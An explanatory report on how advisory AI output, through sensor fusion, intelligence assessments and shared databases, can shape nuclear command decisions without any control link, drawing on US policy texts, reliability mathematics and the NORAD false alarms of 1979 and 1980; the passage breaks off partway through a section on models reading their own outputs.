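# How advisory AI can influence nuclear decisions without any control link

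## How information reaches a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Public debate about artificial intelligence in NC3 has centred on whether a machine could fire a weapon, or order others to fire it, without human involvement. An AI system with no connection to any weapon can also affect a nuclear decision through its *advisory output*. This is anything the system produces for people to read, or for other software to use as information, that cannot itself trigger an action. Examples are an estimate of where a missile will land and a summary of last night's intelligence.

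Such output matters because the people who decide observe almost nothing for themselves. If missiles appear to be on the way, a briefer tells the president. The briefer relies on a warning centre, whose crew relies on software that processes satellite and radar readings. Governments keep most details of these systems secret. Public information about them comes from US doctrine, congressional documents, former officers and outside researchers, and is much fuller for the United States than for any other nuclear state.

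### The American chain, from sensor to order

The US system for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) grew piecemeal over decades. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites estimates of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Retired general Jack Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 of them. US doctrine divides the work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The first three consist almost wholly of gathering, judging and arranging information. Force direction turns a decision into action.

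For a suspected missile attack, the chain runs roughly as follows.

1. Sensors register an event. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after ignition, and ground radars pick up the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. Officers look for confirmation from both, a practice called dual phenomenology because the two sensor types rest on different physical effects.
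2. Software combines the readings into a track and estimates the launch point, the course and the likely area of impact.
3. Crews at warning centres, chiefly those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, judge whether the sensors are working properly and whether the event could be an attack.
4. If the crews cannot dismiss the event, officers convene a conference over secure lines. Records from around 1980 describe a ladder of such calls, from a routine one among duty officers, through a threat assessment conference of senior commanders, to a missile attack conference that brings in the president.
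5. The president hears the assessment, and military and civilian advisers set out the options. The president alone holds the authority to order nuclear use.
6. The president confirms his or her identity with a code. A command centre then sends a short coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is authentic and carry it out.

What is publicly known about the last three steps comes mainly from old inquiries into false alarms and from former officials, and current procedure may differ in detail. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces), described the purpose of the whole system as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop.

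The chain can run in minutes if a president considers launching before enemy warheads arrive. Shanahan points out that leaders may also have days or weeks, and in a slow crisis information reaches them through intelligence assessments, daily briefings, changes of alert level, and revisions of war plans. By the time a radar detects something unusual, the people on the conference call already have a view of what the adversary intends, based on reports written for other purposes.

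Much of this information comes from outside the nuclear system. Saltini and colleagues cite the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, as saying that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions, an overlap specialists call "entanglement". Shanahan adds that many networks, platforms and sensors not listed as NC3 systems still feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

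Information also travels beyond its first reader. In a simplified example from the primer, a warning system detects a launch, and a decision support system (software that processes data to help a person decide) merges the detection with intelligence reports into a picture of the situation. Planners then use both to reorder the list of targets. A mistaken estimate at the start could therefore appear in the warning, the assessment and the options, and might look like three separate reasons for the same conclusion.

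Command systems vary among the other nuclear states, as far as outsiders can tell. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's resembles that of the United States, with hundreds of nodes in a vast, ageing system under a single decision-maker. China's is much simpler and has little Cold War hardware to refit, which makes it easier to install new technology quickly. India places nuclear decisions under a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads a National Command Authority, and a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, runs nuclear affairs. India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs near the political centre, with less infrastructure and a greater risk that one failure disables the whole system. It is much less clear in these four countries than in the United States how a warning travels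 through the system and who may question it on the way.

### Control links, informational coupling and influence

Three terms separate the ways in which one part of such a system can affect another.

A *control link* is a connection through which one component can directly cause another to act, such as the circuit between a launch officer's key and a missile. *Informational coupling* exists when a decision depends on a component's outputs through the information that people and systems use, without a control link. An AI output *influenced* a decision if changing only that output would have changed the decision or its probability.

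The definition of influence translates into a short formula. Let *a* stand for the AI output that people received, *a′* for some other output they might have received, *s* for the rest of the situation and *d* for a decision, such as authorising a strike. The output had influence on *d*, relative to the alternative, if

P(*d* | *a*, *s*) ≠ P(*d* | *a′*, *s*),

where each side is the probability of the decision when someone sets the output to that value and leaves *s* alone. The gap between the two numbers is the size of the influence. "All else" has to mean everything that does not itself follow from the output: the sensor readings, the rules, the adversary's plans, the character of the people. What those people come to believe after they read the output is free to change, since that is the route by which influence travels. The size also depends on the alternative. An alarming estimate may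 have a large influence compared with a reassuring one and almost none compared with a slightly less alarming one.

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear states, a satellite photographs a garrison that nine mobile missile launchers have left. An AI system compares the photographs with earlier movements and adds one line of interpretation. In run A the line is "consistent with a scheduled exercise", and in run B it is "consistent with dispersal before launch". The photographs, the analyst, the commander, the president and the other side's intentions are the same in both runs.

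In both runs the analyst confirms that the launchers have left and puts the interpretation into her own assessment. Two hours later a radar detects an ambiguous track. In run A the officers on the conference call suspect a fault and wait for a second sensor. In run B the commander tells the president that the track fits the preparations already under way, and the president authorises a strike.

The AI system had no control link in either run, so it could not raise an alert, open a line or send a code. It was coupled to the decision through the analyst's assessment, and in this pair of runs it had influence. People do not always respond the same way to the same information, so a fairer comparison would repeat each run a hundred times. If the president authorises a strike in one repetition of run A and in four of run B, the influence is three percentage points. If the numbers are equal, the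 system was still coupled to the decision but had no influence on it, though the same line of text may have changed something earlier, such as the alert level.

Influence is not always harmful. If the launchers really had dispersed for an attack, the line in run B would have been accurate, and a government would want it to affect the decision. The definition also applies whether or not a human is present, and in both runs a person was present at every step.

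### What governments have promised

Official promises of human control differ by a few words, and those words determine how much of the example each promise covers. The oldest of the recent promises comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes it and places it in a paragraph on the risks of unintended escalation. That same year, Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same wording in a United Nations working paper, which Shanahan quotes and which does not mention AI.

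Under President Biden, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned the formula into a prohibition on US agencies. Three weeks later, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a joint, nonbinding affirmation of the formula (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The U.S. Congress wrote its own version into a statement of policy in the annual defence act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed the latest wording, which Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

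| Text | Operative words | Part of the chain they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" during "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Information going up to the president and orders coming down |
| British, French and US working paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The same, for three states |
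| Executive Office of the President, October 2024 | No removal of a human "in the loop" for the same informing and executing actions | The same, as a rule for US agencies |
| US-China affirmation, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision itself |
| U.S. Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | What happens after the decision |
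| Senate committee text for fiscal 2027 | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision itself |

Only the word "informing" covers advisory systems. It applies to every step between the sensor and the president, including the analyst's assessment in the invented case. The US-China wording covers only the president's choice, so a president who based that choice on a machine's mistaken line would still satisfy it.

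Section 1638 covers yet another part of the path. Congress named positive human action in execution, the functioning of weapons, and the validation of communications from command authorities, all of which lie on the outgoing side. On the incoming side, Congress listed the security of early warning networks and the efficiency of planning among the opportunities that AI offers. It also included a general caution that AI must not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

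Even the wide formula gives less protection than it seems to. Both runs of the example comply with it, since a human read the AI output and passed it on. Its key terms are also loose. Software has processed radar and satellite data for decades without a person examining each reading, so "all actions critical to informing" cannot literally mean that a human performs or checks every action. In practice it must mean that a human is involved at some point, but the published sentence doesn't specify where, or how much that person must know about the earlier steps. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found limited clarity among states on what "human-in-the-loop" and "human control" mean.

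The 2024 Framework came closer to addressing the problem by barring agencies from circulating reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without a warning that enabled readers to recognise this. In the example, that rule might have covered the machine's line on its first page, but not the analyst's assessment, because an assessment that a person has checked and partly written no longer rests solely on AI. The Framework also required agencies to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag.

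Several research groups have concluded that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) says it may be "necessary but insufficient" when new technology can undermine the information people use to decide. An article in War on the Rocks notes that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not humans remain in the loop, and proposes that governments set a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. These arguments are based on how such systems work, not on a known nuclear incident involving AI.

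The narrow wording still has advantages, because a ban on machine launch is easy to state and China accepted a version of it. "Informing" has been harder to keep in international texts. Shanahan recounts that an early draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI contained the wider wording, and that the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons at all. The narrow wording is easier to agree on, but it does not cover advisory output.

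### Where the commitments stand in 2026

The Trump administration's main public text on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not restate the 2022 sentence. President Trump signed it on June 5, and it rescinds Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains that the 2024 Framework was a subsidiary document of Biden's memorandum, so the Framework's nuclear prohibition and its rule on labelling AI-only analysis probably lapsed too. This is an inference, because the new memorandum does not name the Framework.

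The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders accountable for lawful use, and calls for an updated directive on autonomous weapons that respects the chain of command. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which may or may not cover nuclear matters.

Nuclear policy documents have not filled this gap. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on March 3, 2026 that he planned no formal posture review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The 2018 review predates the sentence on humans in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has instead been conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review".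 When officials previewed its results in August, their reported remarks concerned limited nuclear options.

The 2022 sentence remains in the last formal review, and none of these documents withdraws it by name or reaffirms it. The closest statement from a serving US official since January 2025 is General Cotton's testimony in March 2025, quoted by Shanahan, that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." His promise covers who has the final say, but not the older commitment about how decisions are informed. A fuller restatement could exist in other testimony, in a statement at the United Nations or in the classified annex.

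Congress may ban machine launch decisions by statute, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on June 5, and the Senate committee finished its own on June 10. The Senate version, reported to the full chamber as *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains the ban shown in the table above. The House version is less detailed and, according to Liang, more deferential to the Pentagon.

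Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise text after the November elections. Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The Senate committee left out a further ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, on AI for nuclear *targeting*, which would have covered a kind of advisory output.

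### AI in and near NC3

The published evidence is clearer about plans to use AI than about actual use. Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement to Congress included a section on NC3 and AI for the first time. Cotton called AI "central" to modernising NC3, with uses in collecting and processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in strategic warning and decision support, and secondarily in targeting. They consider it "highly likely" that integration has begun.

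Part of their case supports that conclusion only weakly. They point to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning centres or the conference calls. The same applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration's use of AI in modernising warheads, which The Washington Times (2025) reported from Senate testimony. These projects show that the nuclear weapons complex is willing to use AI, but they are poor evidence of what a duty officer in a warning centre sees on the screen.

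In September 2025, however, Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven on AI for analysing imagery, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes, that Strategic Command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML is machine learning). The two statements can both be true only if tools that support a decision don't count as part of the formal procedure for making it, even though their advice feeds into that procedure.

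The two accounts agree about the systems surrounding NC3. Shanahan thinks indirect integration into neighbouring systems is "all but certain", including imagery analysis, intelligence, conventional weapons, and the language models that federal agencies were already trying out. Policy has since moved in the same direction. The June 2026 memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and to begin exchanging data and models across classified networks within 120 days. Some outsiders want nuclear planners to go further. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. His piece is advocacy and does not document existing use.

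None of these sources identifies a fielded AI component in the US missile warning feed, the threat conference or the options that advisers present to the president, but they do not rule one out. The public record is even thinner for Russia, China, India and Pakistan. It also does not show whether an American officer who receives an assessment could find out that a model contributed to it. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is influencing their understanding of events, and he asks for explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

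## Sensor fusion and the lost source of a warning

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or track. In missile warning, it reduces many readings to a few symbols and figures before a duty officer looks at the screen. If an AI model takes part in this step, the officer receives its contribution as part of the reading, with no separate line to question. Fusion software without AI has caused similar trouble for decades. The best-documented cases are the false alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in 1979 and 1980.

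### From a hot spot to a confidence level

Fusion usually has four steps: detection, association, combination and display.

In the detection step, software searches a stream of measurements for anything that might be a missile. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that American satellites compared each infrared signature with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared, so a sensitive setting produces many false detections, and a less sensitive one may miss a launch. In the first half of 1980, officers held 2,159 routine conferences, about twelve a day, over sensor readings and equipment changes that posed no threat. They held another 69 over possible threats.

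Association links separate detections into a track. The software predicts where the object should appear next and compares the prediction with each new detection. In one dimension, the comparison is

*d* = |*z* − *ẑ*| / *σ*,

where *z* is the measured position, *ẑ* is the predicted position and *σ* is the typical error of the difference between them. If *d* is small, for example below 3, the software adds the detection to the track. If not, it starts a new track or discards the detection. A similar test decides whether a satellite track and a radar track belong to the same missile. Mistakes are most likely when several objects fly close together.

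Combination turns the evidence from different sensors into a single judgement. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a reading is with and without a missile:

*L* = P(reading | missile) / P(reading | no missile).

If the sensors err independently, the software can multiply their ratios:

odds after the readings = odds before × *L*(satellite) × *L*(radar).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a satellite and a radar each report 90% of real missiles, and that each gives a false report in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no missile. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. If the odds of an attack were one to a million beforehand, a report from one sensor would raise the probability to about 0.09%, and reports from both would raise it to about 45%. Real starting odds are much harder to estimate, but the example shows how much a second sensor's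 report can raise the probability.

The display step converts the result into something an officer can read, such as a number of missiles, an area of impact or a confidence level. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes both automatic warning messages and NORAD's own assessment of how much confidence they deserve. A commander can judge the result only from what the display still contains, and a confidence level of 45% looks the same whether it came from two sensors or from one very convincing reading.

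### Where a learned component enters

Engineers can replace any of these steps with a model that has learned from past data.

| Step | Conventional method | Learned replacement | What the officer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Threshold or stored signature | Classifier that scores each hot spot | The rejected readings and the reason for rejecting them |
| Association | Distance test | Model that pairs detections | The other pairings that were nearly as good |
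| Combination | Product of likelihood ratios | Network that turns all inputs into one score | Each sensor's share, and any assumption of independence |
| Display | Fixed rule for each alert level | Model that ranks alerts | The alerts that ranked too low to appear |

Rejected readings are the hardest loss to notice. If the classifier rejects a real track, nothing appears on the screen, whereas someone can see a false track and doubt it. Conventional thresholds also discard readings, but an engineer can state a threshold in one sentence, and a crew can learn which events tend to cross it.

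*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts rule-based software, which gives consistent, repeatable results, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain and cannot always be replicated. Explaining a network's decisions is usually harder than replicating them. A trained network with fixed settings normally gives the same output for the same input, but a crew would need a reason it could check in two minutes, and it is hard to derive one from a very large number of learned settings.

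The score can also mislead. A network output of 0.97 is not a 97% probability unless engineers have compared such scores with real outcomes in similar situations. Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so nobody can make that comparison for a nuclear crisis.

### Two sensors and one shared stage

Dual phenomenology guards against a false reading from one type of sensor by checking it against another type. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. Two past false alarms show its value. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which has no rocket plume for an infrared satellite to detect. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a false alarm in a Soviet infrared system but would not have produced a matching radar track.

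In the invented example, each sensor gives a false report 1 time in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both give one together 1 time in 1,000,000:

*p*² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that both streams of data pass through the same machine-learning model, and that 1 time in 10,000 this model creates a false track in both. Call that probability *q*. The joint rate becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101.

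This is about a hundred times the original rate. Reliability engineers call such a fault a common-cause failure, because one cause disables two safeguards that were supposed to fail separately. Better sensors would barely help, because the joint rate would still be 1 in 10,000 even if neither sensor ever gave a false report on its own.

The displayed confidence is wrong by a similar factor. With the shared model in place, two matching reports multiply the odds of an attack by about 8,000, not 810,000. From the same starting odds, the probability of an attack is 0.8%, but software that assumes the reports are independent would still show 45%.

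Ordinary tests could even make the shared model look like an improvement. Suppose it also removes 80% of each sensor's own false reports. Each sensor's false-report rate, measured separately, falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, but the rate at which both are wrong together still rises a hundredfold. To detect this rise, testers would have to count joint errors directly, and these are rare. As a rule of thumb, they would need about three million trials without a joint error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

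Two sensors can share a stage even if no one decided to merge them. Engineers might train two separate classifiers on the same simulated attacks, which would lead both to make the same mistakes. They might also let a satellite track lower the threshold at which the radar reports an object, so the radar's confirmation would partly result from the satellite's detection. No public source shows that the current US system has such a dependence. The hundredfold figure is calculated from invented rates and is not an estimate for a real system.

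### One source by two routes

Fusion also produces false confidence when the software treats two reports from one source as independent. In another invented example, a satellite locates a mobile missile launcher with a typical error of 10 km. A command centre receives the location directly, then receives it again inside an intelligence report. If the software averages the two as separate measurements, it reports an error of 10 / √2, or about 7 km. With four copies, it would report 5 km. The real error is still 10 km, because nobody has measured anything new. Double counting also distorts likelihood ratios. A report that should multiply the odds of an attack by 20 multiplies them by 400 if the software counts it twice.

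One remedy is to track common ancestry. Each estimate carries a list of the readings behind it, and the software divides out whatever two estimates share:

*L*(combined) = *L*₁ × *L*₂ / *L*(shared).

If the two reports are copies, all three terms on the right are 20, so the result is correctly 20. This correction is exact, but it needs a record of where every item came from. An analyst who paraphrases a finding can make that record incomplete.

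Covariance intersection is a more cautious method for cases where nobody knows how much two estimates share. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with error variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, it calculates

1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂,

*x* = *V* × [*w* *x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*V*₂],

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion leaves out the weights, so two variances of 100 km² become 50. Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 100, and the reported error stays at 10 km. If the two estimates really were independent, the right answer would have been 7 km and the method has wasted information. With one dimension it does no more than keep the better estimate. It can gain more in two or three dimensions, for example when a radar is precise about distance and a satellite is precise about direction.

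Neither remedy can correct an error in the original reading. Covariance intersection also requires an accurate error estimate from each source, which a learned classifier with an uncalibrated score doesn't provide.

Receiving the same reading by two routes tests the equipment between the sensor and the screen, though it adds no evidence about the missile. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to four command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent its own analysis of that data to the other three. Duty officers there could compare two separate calculations from the same sensors, and in June the comparison exposed a false attack warning.

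### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

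The attack was a simulation. GAO found that test data had entered the computers that handled live warnings. According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Press reports said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that is still often repeated but that the Archive calls a distortion. The U.S. Space Force says that the test simulated a world war and was supposed to use an off-line backup system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. GAO (1985) later testified that lax test procedures were among the causes of the false warnings of that period.

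The data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD concluded that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, because the simulation showed a complete and plausible attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it did not look like a local glitch because it appeared in more than one place. The centres' displays matched only because they had all received the same false data. According to Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, whom the National Security Archive quotes, the alarm ended when other warning systems showed no launches.

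The false alarms of June 1980 began later in the chain. NORAD's main computers had processed the sensor data correctly, and a smaller machine then put the results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines worked, normally with zeros as the number of missiles. A faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the results to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles and soon 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert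 lasted about half an hour.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers recognised the error: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts had different numbers. Brown adds that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the attack. This helped expose the fault, but it also meant NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

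On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a single circuit, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests.

The repairs restored some of the missing information about sources. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and a program that traced each message through its preparation. It also replaced the blank attack messages with ordinary test messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. The Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep test data away from live warnings.

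Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible response. GAO thought that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford scholar Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. This was a realistic possibility, because on 15 March 1980 a launch during a Soviet submarine exercise near Japan had briefly seemed to threaten the United States. If the circuit had failed that day, the sensors would also have shown missiles, and officers would have lost their best clue that the warning was false.

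In these cases, much depended on comparing the processed result with the raw sensor indications. If a learned model sits between the sensors and both displays, that comparison is no longer a check on the model. The model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than random 2s. The 1979 simulation is the closer parallel, because it was consistent enough to resemble an attack. A classifier trained on simulated attacks might well have rated it as genuine.

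### Learned filters for missile tracks

The clearest public example of machine learning in US missile warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a program by the defence company Northrop Grumman. In January 2024, C4ISRNET reported that the company was developing it for the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect missile launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the program uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

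Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, says that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. This workload explains the interest in software that reduces false tracks. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports the 80% reduction and a plan to begin operational use in 2025. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the software's state of development in 2024, so it is uncertain whether the Space Force now relies on it.

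If the two figures describe the same stream of tracks, an 80% reduction would leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. A track that passed the filter would be about five times as likely to be real as an unfiltered one. That would substantially help crews who must stay alert through thousands of harmless events.

The 80% figure does not measure how often the filter would reject a real missile. To show with 95% confidence that it rejects fewer than 1 in 1,000, testers would need to run it on roughly 3,000 real launches without it rejecting any. The published numbers imply only about five real events a month, so collecting that many would take more than 40 years. Testers can also use simulations and recorded launches, but these may not resemble a large attack or a new type of missile.

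*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, calls for AI that combines radar, video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. The software must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would send them to human operators through visual displays and to other command software through direct data feeds. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with the strain on operators in recent missile and drone wars. The project covers space and missile threats in general, and its description does not mention nuclear warning.

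The Defense Innovation Unit's request addresses some of the problems of fusion by requiring transparent reasoning, confidence scores and data provenance, meaning a record of where the information came from. But it could also lead the system to count the same evidence twice. An intelligence report may rely on a satellite image that the software also receives separately. The unit also wants the system's analysis captured for use in workflows and training models, so an earlier conclusion could later be mistaken for new evidence. Designers could prevent both problems, but only if the provenance record goes back to the original readings.

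Several writers expect AI to make early warning safer. Saltini and colleagues think AI-driven sensor fusion will reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. Messmer argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Agahi adds that AI could spot unusual sensor readings that point to a fault, and notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

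The events of 1980 only partially support this last argument. A learned anomaly detector might have noticed the random 2s, but so would a simple rule comparing each outgoing message with the data behind it, which NORAD installed afterwards. The case for learned methods is stronger for faults that nobody can describe in advance and for the thousands of natural events that resemble launches. Their benefit is most convincing when one display shows the model's output and the unfiltered readings remain available on another.

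### Whether attribution can recover the source

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs after the fact. Among the best known are Shapley values, which come from a method of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. Each input receives the average change in the output that it causes when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. With a satellite track *A* and a radar track *B*, the value for *A* is

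*φ*(*A*) = ½[*v*(*A*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*A*, *B*) − *v*(*B*)],

where *v* is the model's score when it receives only the inputs in brackets, and ∅ means none of them. Suppose that the score is 0 with no tracks, 0.2 with either track alone and 0.9 with both. Each track then receives ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.45. An officer could see that both sensors mattered equally, which the single score of 0.9 would have hidden.

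This answer would be seriously misleading if an earlier shared model had created both tracks. The satellite and the radar would still receive 0.45 each, and the shared model would receive nothing because it was not listed as an input. A common-cause failure would then look like independent confirmation. Double counting causes a similar error. If the model receives two copies of the same report, and either copy alone would produce a score of 0.8, each is assigned 0.4, so the officer sees two moderate sources instead of one strong one.

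Engineers can correct the first error by including the shared model as an input. They would have to rerun the system on the original readings with that model switched off or replaced by a simpler program. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0, the model created the alarm, and the Shapley calculation adds little to that finding. For duplicate reports, engineers would have to group the copies, which requires the same record of which reports share a source as the fusion remedy does.

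An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of inputs, so 20 inputs require more than a million scores. Sampling reduces the work but makes the result approximate. Someone must also decide whether a "missing" radar track means an empty sky, an average day or a broken radar, and each choice can give different values. Readings that a filter rejected earlier receive no value, because they never reached the model that produced the score.

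Shapley values are therefore more useful to engineers investigating an alarm afterwards than to an officer who must decide within minutes whether it is real. The officer can check the alarm better against sensor indications that bypass the model, shown next to the fused result as they were on the boards in 1980. Such a display would bring back some of the false alarms that the model removes, and designers would have to decide how many a crew can handle.

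## Shared databases

An entry in a military database can stay in use for decades, whereas a warning track matters for minutes. Armed forces keep lists of an adversary's units and equipment, called orders of battle, and records of what is at each site. Planners, analysts and software use them long before a crisis. An AI output that enters such a record can affect a decision years after anyone last looked at the evidence for that output.

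### How an output becomes a fact

In a hypothetical case, a model compares satellite images of a depot in March and writes "probable missile storage, 60%", along with its name and the date of the images. That night a program copies new findings into a database that several headquarters share. This database has a field for a site's function but none for confidence or authorship, so the program copies only "missile storage". In June a planning tool selects every missile storage site in the country, and the depot appears beside sites that analysts have studied for years. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 40 of every 100 entries copied from its 60% findings are wrong, and a reader cannot tell which entries came from the model.

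Uncertainty can be lost even if the database has a field for it. A rule that stores every result above 50% confidence as a "yes" makes 51% and 99% look the same. Users may also see the confidence figure and ignore it.

Keeping a confidence figure in a shared database helps only if the figure is accurate. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting model in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. It also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do better, but anyone reading an entry later would still need to know whether a model or an analyst identified the object, and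 in what weather.

A model can also affect a record without writing in it. If it ranks a site low on the list for review, analysts leave the entry alone and the entry ages. Suppose that 2% of sites change their use each year. The chance that an unreviewed entry is still right after *n* years is

0.98ⁿ.

After ten years this is about 82%, so roughly 180 of every 1,000 such entries would be wrong. Without a date, each would look the same as when someone wrote it.

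### When a model reads its own output

Stored outputs can return to the model that produced them, either as input for a new assessment or as training examples.

Suppose that the odds of missiles at the depot start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that the satellite images have a likelihood ratio of 2. One reading raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. A month later there are no new images, but the model finds its own entry, treats it as a separate report of equal strength and doubles the odds again. After *n* rounds,

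odds = ¼ × 2ⁿ.

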